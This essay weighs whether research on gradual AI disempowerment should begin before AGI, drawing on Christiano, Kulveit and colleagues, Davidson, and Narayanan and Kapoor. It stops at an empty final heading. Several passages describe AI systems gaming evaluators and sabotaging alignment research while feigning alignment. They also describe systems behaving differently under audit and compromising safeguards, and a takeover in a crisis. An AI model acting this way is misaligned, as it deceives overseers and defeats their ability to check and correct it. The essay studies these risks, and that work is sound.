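# Should technical work on gradual AI catastrophe start before AGI arrives?

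## What gradual failure is, and what has to be timed

Gradual failure is a lasting loss of human influence that builds up through many small steps that each make sense on their own, without a coordinated seizure of power by artificial intelligence (AI). Firms, governments and individuals hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are quicker, cheaper or better at the task. Enough of these handovers together could leave people unable to steer their own economies and states, even though no person or AI system planned that outcome.

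Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about when to work on it. Some technical work might be worth doing today, while other work might be better left until AI systems acquire particular abilities on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or until AGI itself arrives. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The choice depends a good deal on how the failure would unfold and how long people could still reverse it.

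### A welfare agency in three stages

An imaginary agency pays disability and housing benefits. Its several hundred caseworkers can tell from a file of medical letters and rent receipts whether a claimant qualifies.

At first, the agency has an AI system read each claim and recommend an award or a refusal, and a caseworker makes the decision. Claimants get an answer in two weeks instead of two months. After a few years the caseworkers follow the recommendation almost every time, and when they overrule it they are wrong more often than right. So the agency lets the system decide and keeps its caseworkers for appeals. From then on nobody trains to decide claims, and the experienced staff retire. When a charity complains that refusals for people with mental illness seem too frequent, the agency has no one left who could judge a hundred files afresh, so it can only ask a second AI system to check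 the first.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe both parts of that ending in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They write that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to acquire it, so the skill is left to machines sooner. They also warn that official decisions by AI may become too complex for people to review meaningfully, or that reviewing them may itself require more AI.

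The agency loses influence at the second stage and the means of regaining it at the third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation might fail, scores the two separately. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how much effective influence people have at a given time, and the other falls as permanent loss becomes more likely. Formal authority can outlast both influence and the means of regaining it, as when the minister still signs the agency's annual report.

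### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), set out an early version of the threat in March 2019, in the first part of *What failure looks like*. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work and keep those. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote can't use this method, because no quick count shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano's other examples are fewer reported crimes versus less crime, higher reported satisfaction versus a good life, and wealth on paper versus real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can count, and machine learning strengthens this tendency because it finds what works by searching through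 enormous numbers of strategies and scoring them.

The problem then develops gradually. People build proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and set AI to improve them. At first, improving the proxy also advances the real aim. Later the proxy improves but the real aim doesn't, as when a police force lowers complaints by suppressing them or a company raises profit by manipulating its customers. People notice and repair the proxy. But as the arrangement grows more complicated, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error as well, and the repair process is then also optimized for a measurable target. In the welfare agency, the ministry might treat appeals as a sign of bad decisions. The system finds that a certain wording in refusal letters leads fewer people to appeal, and every report to the ministry shows an improvement.

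Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted that AI would behave like this. In the comments under his post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (January 2021), he distinguished frequent measurements, which developers can repeat often enough to train a system, from occasional ones, which they can use only to check a deployed system. A system trained on the frequent measurements has had no training in gaming the occasional ones, so the occasional ones should expose it. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two. He replied that developers will keep whatever does well on the occasional check, and that with either kind of measurement, "looks good to a human evaluator" differs from "is good". In a generous example, he supposed that training uses human judgements of the results after a week, the check uses judgements after a year, and people really care about the judgement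 after a hundred years. Even then, he thought it quite possible to end up with systems that do well at one year and go wrong later. Neither had experiments to settle the matter, and Christiano said it was a wide open empirical question how far what systems learn on short tasks carries over to long ones.

In the same exchange, Christiano corrected a misreading that matters for timing. Ngo had thought the slow story was about narrow systems that are good at one measurable task but lack a wider understanding of the world. Christiano replied that its systems do understand the world, and that he feared they would be able to plan over longer periods than any they were trained on. Only the humans work by trial and error, when they choose among systems without understanding how they work.

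### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions rather than from machine learning. Their argument concerns economies, cultures and states, and it has six steps.

The first claim is that these systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. The paper calls this alignment too, without meaning that the systems are just or satisfy everyone. For example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, thanks to farmers, hauliers and baristas who mostly look after their own interests.

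People have kept it going so far by steering these systems in two ways (claim two). They steer explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because none of these systems can run without them. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government needs productive taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

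If AI does the work instead, both kinds of steering weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is the third claim, and most of the argument depends on it. Workers can't pressure an employer by striking if the employer doesn't need them. The nearest real case is the rentier state, where the government lives on oil or similar income, so it needs less from taxpayers and has less reason to heed them. This is a partial test at best, because rentier states still rely on human officials and soldiers. The paper itself notes that even the worst regimes of the past depended on people, so history holds no example of the full effect.

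Claim four adds that AI may make existing faults worse. Where a market or bureaucracy already rewards results that harm people, a more capable optimiser will get those rewards more efficiently. This argument overlaps with Christiano's. Recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive by optimising for attention, and stronger systems could find more human weaknesses and find them sooner.

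Claim five is that a failing institution can damage a healthy one just as well as the healthy one can restrain it, and that even a well-meant rescue may only move the problem. Suppose AI takes over most jobs and the state taxes the profits of AI to pay everyone an income. People keep their standard of living, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The problem has moved from the economy to the state, which may not stay benevolent.

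If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". "Gradual Disempowerment" makes this its sixth claim and counts it as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The paper allows for a milder form, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and a harsher one, in which AI-driven activity outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

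The first two claims describe the present and are fairly uncontroversial. The later steps require AI to replace people in almost every role, because after earlier waves of automation workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. The last step is a forecast with no date attached. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the forecast also leaves out politics. It includes only feedback that speeds the decline, as if a society would head for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition, but largely to explain why it would fail. They argue that protest loses its force against a state that doesn't need the protesters, and that people who refuse to adopt AI lose ground to those who do. They believe that people can still intervene today, but they say little about the possibility of an early,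 successful popular backlash.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow catastrophe, in which lesser harms from AI, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse and could reach completion during a year of record economic growth.

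### How it differs from a power-seeking takeover

In a power-seeking takeover, AI systems deliberately acquire control against human wishes, but a gradual failure can leave people in much the same condition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses Kulveit and colleagues alongside work by Bales on takeover, which names three ways AI could disempower people: it can dominate them, undermine their power to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. The last two would also describe the end of a gradual failure. Timing depends less on that end state than on how visible the harm is while it grows and whether anyone resists correction.

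A takeover depends on concealment. The second part of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that seek influence and behave well for that very reason, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem safe. Scattered failures may give some warning. Then comes a point, probably during a war or another crisis, at which people could no longer recover if many systems failed together; the systems stop cooperating, and the destruction is plain to everyone. (Christiano also allows for a bloodless version, in which generals give an order and find that nothing happens.)

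Gradual failure can happen in the open. Anyone could count how many claims the software decides or how many caseworkers have left, but people would disagree about whether the figures are bad news. Christiano expects informed observers to be unsure, because incomes will be rising for a while, and he doubts that everyone will recognise the failure at any single moment. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect prosperity to mask the shift in economic power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty with military AI, where the losses of human control may be too subtle for anyone to detect until people have already given up their authority.

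A power-seeking system resists correction on its own behalf. It can behave well under test and may compromise the safeguards people set against it, so researchers face something like an opponent. Gradual failure can happen without one, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and as the work of many agents. Correction still meets resistance, but from parties with ordinary reasons. The welfare agency has spent its salary budget on other things, claimants like quick answers, and a ministry that returned to human decisions would look slow beside its neighbours. In Christiano's story, millions of optimisers, each pursuing a simple goal of its own, eventually oppose large repairs. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a workforce of 100 billion AI employees and said that by then nearly all the "people" who do anything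 in the world, including the machines, would not want the change undone.

Gradual failure and takeover are hard to tell apart in their late stages. Ngo asked why people couldn't keep studying alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones later. Christiano answered that they might try too late and fail, and that the slow decline may turn abrupt if people resist. Much research on timing is about takeover, so its results apply to gradual failure only where they don't depend on a hidden adversary or a sudden end.

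### Two capabilities, and two ways to respond

The dispute about timing centres on two capabilities. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it or using it for real. Suppose the welfare agency's auditors mix fake claims in with real ones. A system with situational awareness might recognise the fake claims, perhaps because their addresses do not exist, and treat them more generously than real ones.

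Long-term planning, which some authors call agentic planning, means choosing and carrying out many dependent steps towards a distant goal. Software that scores one claim at a time does no long-term planning, but a system told to halve the agency's costs in five years would do a lot of it. It might redesign the forms, use the new data to rearrange the staffing, and then draft the case for a change in the law.

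People who favor waiting would start the work when these capabilities arrive, because they think governments could still restrict the uses of AI at that point. It is less clear how far gradual failure depends on these capabilities. The systems Christiano describes understand the world and plan ahead, but Kulveit and colleagues hold that the process can run without any deliberate action by AI, as long as people and institutions follow their local incentives.

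People can respond with law or with technical work, meaning research and engineering that changes or measures how AI systems behave. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams outcompete people because they are more efficient, while their output departs from human values, the drift can begin long before full automation. This argument applies to the welfare agency's first stage, when a caseworker still decides.

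Use-based regulation applies to what an AI system is used for, whichever model is used. An example is a law that lets only a human official refuse a benefit. Model-based regulation applies to the model or its developer. For example, a law might require companies to test every model above a certain size before release.

### The question

There are few researchers, and a year one of them spends on gradual failure is a year not spent on other work. Punting means deliberately leaving a problem until people know more or have better tools. Whether punting makes sense for a given piece of work depends partly on its lead time, which is the time between starting the work and having a usable result. It also depends on the work's carry-over, the share of the value of early research that still applies to later, different systems, and on how well regulation could keep the situation from getting worse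 in the meantime.

Even within the welfare agency, these considerations can favor doing some work early and other work later. Engineers can measure how well caseworkers judge claims without help only while the agency still has caseworkers. A test of whether the system conceals its plans from auditors may mean little until there is a system that makes plans. The question is therefore which technical work against gradual failure a limited number of researchers should do before AI systems have situational awareness and long-term planning, and which they should do after.

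## The case for waiting until the capabilities appear

One possible answer is to do none of this work until AI systems have situational awareness and long-term planning. Until then researchers would work on threats that could arrive suddenly, and governments would deal with harmful uses of AI as they turned up. Several writers have defended parts of this position, but some of them would reject other parts, so the whole argument belongs to none of them. In its strongest form it has five premises:

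1. A gradual failure grows slowly enough that people will see it while they can still reverse it.
2. People will understand the problem much better once it has begun than they can today.
3. When the two capabilities appear, governments will still be able to restrict the uses of AI.
4. Researchers will have better tools by then, including AI systems that can do research themselves.
5. Researchers are scarce, and sudden threats can't wait.

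The first four are reasons to think that waiting does little harm. The fifth suggests that a lot would be given up by starting now, because someone has to stop doing other work.

Defenders of waiting must also explain why the work should wait for these two capabilities rather than for the first signs of harm. They could say that a system that can't plan is still a tool with one job, so the welfare agency can switch off its software if it dislikes how claims are decided. Researchers who experimented on systems that can't plan might also be studying the wrong thing if the threat is the one Christiano describes. But the two capabilities matter much less if the threat is the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

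### The contrast with sudden threats

The fullest source for these premises is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson compares gradual disempowerment with a power-seeking AI takeover and with an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. He argues that work on those two dangers is urgent because by the time either is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AIs or people will be pushing to bring it about. He thinks gradual disempowerment leaves more time. He expects that as it starts to play out, people will understand it much better and respond much more effectively than they could today, and that they could use powerful AI to help. He concludes that all this "suggests punting work on this". He adds that if everyone really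 were losing all their power, everyone would have an extremely strong incentive to stop it.

The welfare agency example shows why he might be right about understanding. A researcher who wanted to protect claimants before the agency bought any software would have to guess what might go wrong, whether the wording of the refusal letters, the retirement of the caseworkers or something nobody has thought of. Five years later, the researcher could study a long record of decisions and a charity's complaints.

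There is some evidence that people predict social effects badly even when they predict the technology well. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discuss this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he thought AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, while those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. They also note that the harms of flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, whereas the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. This is one forecaster and a few examples, chosen by people with a view to defend. But gradual failure is a social effect above all, so the difficulty applies to it directly. (The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about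 distant problems in general.)

As for scarcity, Davidson says that work on takeovers and coups is urgent, but he doesn't count researchers. Others come closer to ranking the problems. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the future into Phase 1, when people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and Phase 2, when they face gradual disempowerment. They reach Phase 2 only if they succeed in Phase 1. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Kulveit and colleagues thought it might be better to work directly on the assumptions behind the post's scenarios than on something "systemic", because if those assumptions failed, the result would be catastrophic in a much wider range of cases.

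Neither of these settles when to start. Even if people have to solve Phase 1 first, they may need results for Phase 2 right afterwards. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that gradual disempowerment will be "solved by default" as one reason not to find it pressing, but still thinks some people should probably focus on it.

### Two basins

Davidson's most original argument for waiting is that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI systems stay somewhat misaligned, and he doubts they would stay that way. If they are badly misaligned, he says, the threat is a power-seeking takeover, and if they are very well aligned, he doesn't think gradual disempowerment happens.

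He imagines people assigning millions of superintelligent AI systems to solve alignment. These systems think more than a hundred times as fast as humans and work for years while the decline unfolds, so each does more than three centuries of thinking in three years. With so much research, he expects two basins of attraction. In mathematics, a basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end state, as a ball released anywhere on the sides of a bowl rolls to the bottom.

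In one basin, the systems are aligned enough to make some progress on alignment, so each generation is better aligned than the last and does better alignment research. In the other, they are misaligned enough that they don't make much progress. Davidson gives two reasons why this might happen without people realising. The systems might be sabotaging the research while pretending to be aligned, in which case people face a takeover threat. Or their training might have rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call outer misalignment. Such a system seeks reward and isn't trying to help solve alignment, but it doesn't stop people from improving their oversight. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, and he seems to expect their fixes to produce either real alignment or AI that seeks power.

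If he is right, technical work aimed specifically at gradual failure has little to contribute now. Either AI systems will later do it faster and better, or the real threat will be a takeover, which would require different work. But he grants that the middle condition might persist, or that people might solve alignment technically and then choose not to make AI truthful or loyal to human interests. He thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment is most useful in those worlds.

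The argument depends on superintelligent researchers arriving before much damage is done. The welfare agency can replace all its caseworkers with far less capable software, and a later breakthrough in alignment would not bring them back. The argument also depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research. Christiano distinguishes work that is good from work that looks good to an evaluator. Systems that have learned to please evaluators could produce alignment research that only looks good, and the evaluators might mistake it for the first basin. Davidson thinks people would notice, and Christiano's story gives reasons to doubt it, but neither has experiments on such systems. Kulveit also objects, for a separate reason, to leaving the problem to future AI.

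### Would everyone lose power?

Another reason Davidson doesn't prioritize the threat is that he doubts all people would lose power unless AI were misaligned. He considers the economy, culture and the state in turn.

People might stop earning wages, he says, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earn wages, companies can quickly make more computing power and run more systems, so competition may push those wages down to the cost of running a system, leaving the systems little to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

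In culture, AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. People exploited by this content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were doing well. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and he thinks so few people could reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also objects to treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and refusing to let well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake.

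Kulveit answered in the comments under Davidson's post. He had warned in his paper that people who live on benefits depend on the state, and he now argued that people who live on capital do too, because a state has to enforce their property rights. He also argued that culture shapes what people want to buy, so whoever produces most of it strongly influences demand. He added that formal power need not be real power. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. Another commenter replied that British kings lost their power through a rebellion, an execution and an overthrow, which is much closer to a takeover than to a subtle loss of power. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their own displacement and change the AI's goals.

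Davidson's argument is fairly convincing about the people at the very top but much less so about everyone else. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, and he thinks this could happen without anyone trying to seize power, if the elite let markets and competition run. He calls the result power concentration. The name makes little difference to a claimant whom the welfare agency has wrongly refused, but it matters to the case for waiting, because late repairs remain possible if a few people keep the power to order them. However, those few would have suffered least from the delay.

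### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tries to build the most convincing version of the threat he doubts. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and those who deploy it gain a large advantage over those who hold back.

People then adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are already doing. They come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own preferences, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. They prefer AI that plays down the risks. A few firms still sell truthful AI, but most people deny that it is more truthful and take its warnings as an attack on their status. Anyone who wants to keep a share of the future has to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit while diverting more than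 99% of the value to the AI's own goals.

He also asks why the people in charge don't coordinate to stop it. There are hundreds of them, in companies and governments, and they aren't going to die, so their selfish reasons for acting are weak. Agreements between countries are also hard to verify, because one country's AI has to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it will keep a promise. The second country refuses because the inspector might pass on what it learns. The millions of available AI researchers don't help either, because alignment might get harder as AI grows more intelligent, and a shrinking share of the economy goes into studying it.

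Davidson finds this coherent and interesting, but he thinks a change on this scale is unlikely. Culture often changes radically because older generations die off, and he doesn't expect that here. He also expects power to be more concentrated than in the story, which would make coordination easier. He then considers a harder version where alignment has been solved. Companies stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and they deceive themselves about this, until even their own staff get no warning. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't think the threat is large. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to things they can't check. A company's employees would also have strong reasons to want a truthful model for themselves.

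Davidson doesn't return to punting after this, although the steelman weakens the case for it most. In the story, developers do less and less research into what people are losing, because the findings embarrass them and few people are interested. Understanding gets worse as the decline proceeds, people refuse to see the harm, and the AI they might have used to study it tells them what they like to hear. Three of the reasons for waiting (that people will see the problem, understand it better and have better tools) would then fail together from the same cause. Someone who finds the story unlikely can still accept Davidson's advice, but the advice is riskier than it looks when those reasons are treated as independent.

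### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason to expect time to respond. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent better methods quickly, but companies then have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to use electric power.

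Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which nobody could know when a prediction would have been useful.

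Governments can act on each use of AI when it becomes important. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "as and when new areas arise", people "can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In a later guide, they argue more generally that AI causes benefit and harm when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene, however fast the underlying models improve.

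This is good support for the premise that governments can still restrict uses, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend waiting. Their main policy is resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm, and they define it as acting now, before the harm occurs. They want governments to fund more research on AI risks, monitor how people use AI and build early warning systems. They say these measures would help however AI develops, and the guide extends resilience to diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to them the thesis that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. That is only partly fair, because although they say it isn't useful to picture a world beyond the advanced AI they describe, much of their policy section is about preparing.

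They also limit their argument. They leave out military AI. They think accumulating harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, so they aren't offering a plan against a permanent loss of human influence. They accept that regulators may come too late if adoption is very fast, although they had seen no fast adoption in high-stakes tasks when they wrote. They also contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people know what failed and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas the harms of social media are much harder to trace to a product, researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual failure looks more like social media, since nobody could point to the day on which the welfare agency's software did the damage.

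In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their earlier argument about slow adoption applied to jobs, not misuse, because a criminal can use AI to cause harm without first reorganising a company. That distinction helps the case for waiting, since gradual failure does have to pass through organisations that reorganise themselves. But the essay also calls the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency rules, which have support from people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI. So a government may keep the ability to restrict a use of AI and still not do it.

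### If a premise fails

The case for waiting depends most heavily on people noticing the decline in time. If they don't, nobody will start the postponed work, however good the tools have become. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity may hide the decline, and their co-author David Duvenaud suggested on Robert Wiblin's podcast that the comfortable period might be long. "Gradual" doesn't have to mean decades, either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses the word only in contrast to more sudden scenarios and warns that there may not be many years. Forecasters also disagree about the pace of AI progress. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady improvement from year to year, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. If people can't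 count on noticing the decline unaided, researchers should start working on ways to measure it now, but that isn't a reason to start the rest of the work early.

If people learn little about the problem from experience, early work would be about as well aimed as later work. Researchers might still postpone it because they see takeover as more urgent, but they could no longer expect waiting to improve the work.

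Regulation and AI research assistance can partly replace each other. If only regulation fails, the outcome depends on whether AI can solve the problem before the losses become permanent. If only the AI tools fall short, human researchers have to do the work in whatever time regulation gives them. The two premises assume very different futures, since Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is not a coherent idea and Davidson relies on millions of superintelligent researchers. A defender of waiting can therefore argue that regulation will keep up if AI develops slowly, and that AI will solve the problem if it develops fast.

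Waiting is hardest to defend if, within a few years, AI becomes good enough for most agencies to replace their caseworkers, but not good enough, or honest enough, to be trusted with alignment research. Both premises might then fail, and researchers would need to have results ready when the capabilities appeared. A five-year project would have to start five years earlier, and nobody would know the date in advance.

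Finally, the researchers might not be interchangeable. An economist who studies how agencies lose skilled staff, or an engineer who builds tools for auditing benefit decisions, may have little to contribute to preventing a takeover by power-seeking AI. Asking these people to wait would then free hardly anyone for more urgent work, even if the other four premises were true.

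## The case for starting now

The case for starting now begins with Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025). Kulveit had been discussing gradual disempowerment with people for a year and a half, and alignment researchers in particular had told him that the problem could wait, since either future aligned AI would solve it or humanity was doomed anyway. He answers them there, although he writes more about how people avoid the argument than about when anyone should do research. His co-author David Duvenaud and various commenters have supplied other parts of the case.

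### The shell game

Kulveit compares arguments about institutions to a shell game, in which a swindler hides a pea under one of three shells and shuffles them, and the victim always picks the wrong one. He takes the comparison from an earlier post about alignment plans, where the hard part always seemed to lie in some component other than the one under discussion. When he says automation could leave people with little economic power, others answer that the state will redistribute the income. When he says a state may care less about citizens whose work and taxes it doesn't need, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. When he says culture may drift once human minds no longer carry most of it, they look to economic policy or the government again.

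Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable on its own. But all three institutions serve people partly because they need people, so the same change weakens all of them. An institution that rescues another also comes under more strain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy, the state and culture each have a one in ten chance of failing people. The chance that all three fail is one in a thousand if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they have a single common cause. Kulveit finds the mistake of treating the institutions separately especially common among specialists, who have good methods for studying one institution but take the others for granted.

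A reader of the post asked why none of this had happened already, given that modern economies support many people who don't work, pay taxes or buy much. Another reader answered that people who do take part in the economy care about relatives who don't. A third mentioned Belarus, where large protests after an election did not sway the rulers.

Pensioners and others receive support even though the economy doesn't need them. This is a real difficulty for Kulveit's argument, but it may show only that the decline would be slow. Workers vote for pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old. If AI did nearly all the work, those workers would become dependants too and could no longer protect the pensioners. Still, people may continue to receive support out of habit or affection long after institutions stop needing them. If that lasted for decades, defenders of waiting would have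 the time they want.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the joint failure for another reason, in a response that *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* reprints. He says that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit anyone except extreme criminals. He expects AI systems to collude too little to exploit people this way, so he thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely. The essay replies that people can lose their influence without any collusion, through many separate choices, because companies that keep people in their decisions lose to companies that don't. Cowen's argument is reassuring about the risk that AI systems will band together to take what people have, but less so about the risk that people will no longer be needed, because employers can all stop hiring them without agreeing to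 do so.

Waiting is riskier because the institution that people expect to rescue them may be failing too. But this argument includes no dates, and the remedies are mostly political and economic.

### Whom future AI will serve

Kulveit considers the idea of leaving the problem to aligned AI more carefully. He dismisses as a strawman the easy retort that people would then keep control by doing exactly what the AI told them. He allows that gradual catastrophe may be just another problem that better thinking can solve.

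Kulveit replies that, on the current path, nobody will have a superhuman system in the garage that faithfully represents them. The smarter a system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government created it, and the social and economic process behind it shapes what it is aligned to. Solving technical alignment could make an AI loyal to its principal (whoever it acts for), but it wouldn't determine who or what the principal is. Kulveit argues that before superintelligence exists, the institutions building it will already be full of weaker AI, which will have made people less relevant to them and changed their incentives. For the principal to be an ordinary individual, society would first have to be restructured fairly radically, giving individuals power that companies, bureaucracies and states now hold.

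Suppose that ten years after its last caseworker retired, the welfare agency asks a superintelligent adviser whether it should hire people again. The finance ministry bought the adviser, and the ministry's officials have for years judged the agency by its costs and number of appeals. The adviser can be honest and perfectly aligned with those officials and still recommend no change. In a related discussion, one commenter imagined a more forthcoming adviser that tells a citizen the government needs massive reform. It then apologises that it can't explain how to destabilise the government, because government-aligned overseers are watching it.

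This reply is a serious problem for Davidson's suggestion to put off the work until powerful AI can help, because that AI might not serve the people who need the help. But the reply assumes that weaker AI has enough time to change institutions before superintelligence arrives. If the interval is two or three years, the institutions in charge will still be much like today's. They may have changed completely after thirty years, but governments will also have had that long to respond. Kulveit doesn't measure how much AI has changed its developers' goals so far. He also agrees that a sudden jump in capabilities could come first, and he considers that risk unacceptably high.

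*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more open to delegation. It calls having AI solve alignment highly unwise, since people would need a well-aligned AI to begin with, but says that once they have one, asking it how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work. The essay still advises against relying on this, because people may have taken irreversible steps by then, or may discover that the solution takes a long time to prepare.

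### Whether good advice is enough

A commenter under that essay argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem corrigibility would solve. The word usually describes AI that accepts correction, but the commenter meant AI that works as an extension of its user rather than as an independent agent. Using it would be like having a prosthetic leg, while using other AI is like being carried in a sedan chair. The commenter conceded that this was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

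A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The co-author wasn't certain, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

In one example, several local powers in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to positions they can't abandon, while the less sophisticated ones reject any complicated deal for fear of a trap. In another, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have loyal human representatives. The representatives see the danger, but they earn less than humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and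 fairly powerless constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

The monkeys have nothing to offer the city, so the example assumes much of what it is supposed to show. The diplomats are a better example because researchers could test part of it. They could have AI agents negotiate for people with conflicting interests and see whether more capable agents reach better agreements. If so, technical work on loyal personal AI would look more valuable. Otherwise, loyal AI would leave people in the same trap, and they would have to rely more on treaties and laws.

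Comments on *Ten Different Ways of Thinking About Gradual Disempowerment*, a post written by another of the paper's coauthors about a year after the paper, offer some support for the hopeful answer. One commenter expects people to cooperate more and prevent abuses of power if AI makes all of them more capable. That outcome depends on AI spreading power widely. Another commenter doubts it will, because power is already very uneven and superintelligence would probably make it more so.

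### Duvenaud's forecast

Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested AI systems for alignment. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he gave a 70–80% probability of doom by 2100, meaning a world where he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed. People in such a world might not be literally dead, but they might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

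This estimate covers more than gradual failure. The future Duvenaud finds most likely is one where people get some way along gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or where a much faster takeover happens. The number also depends heavily on his values, so someone who shares all his predictions could be far less worried. He counts it as close to doom if competition replaces humanity, including his own family, with other beings, even fairly interesting ones. If he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, he would put the probability at only 5–10%, mostly for the case where one stable power takes charge and gets values wrong.

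Defenders of waiting expect people to see the decline and some of them to keep their capital. Duvenaud's counterexample is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. So ownership and foresight may not be enough to keep a group on top. But the aristocracy declined over generations and lived comfortably for most of that time, which makes it a poor example of an emergency. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his story, and he thinks people might keep some small income forever.

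### Losing the ability to respond

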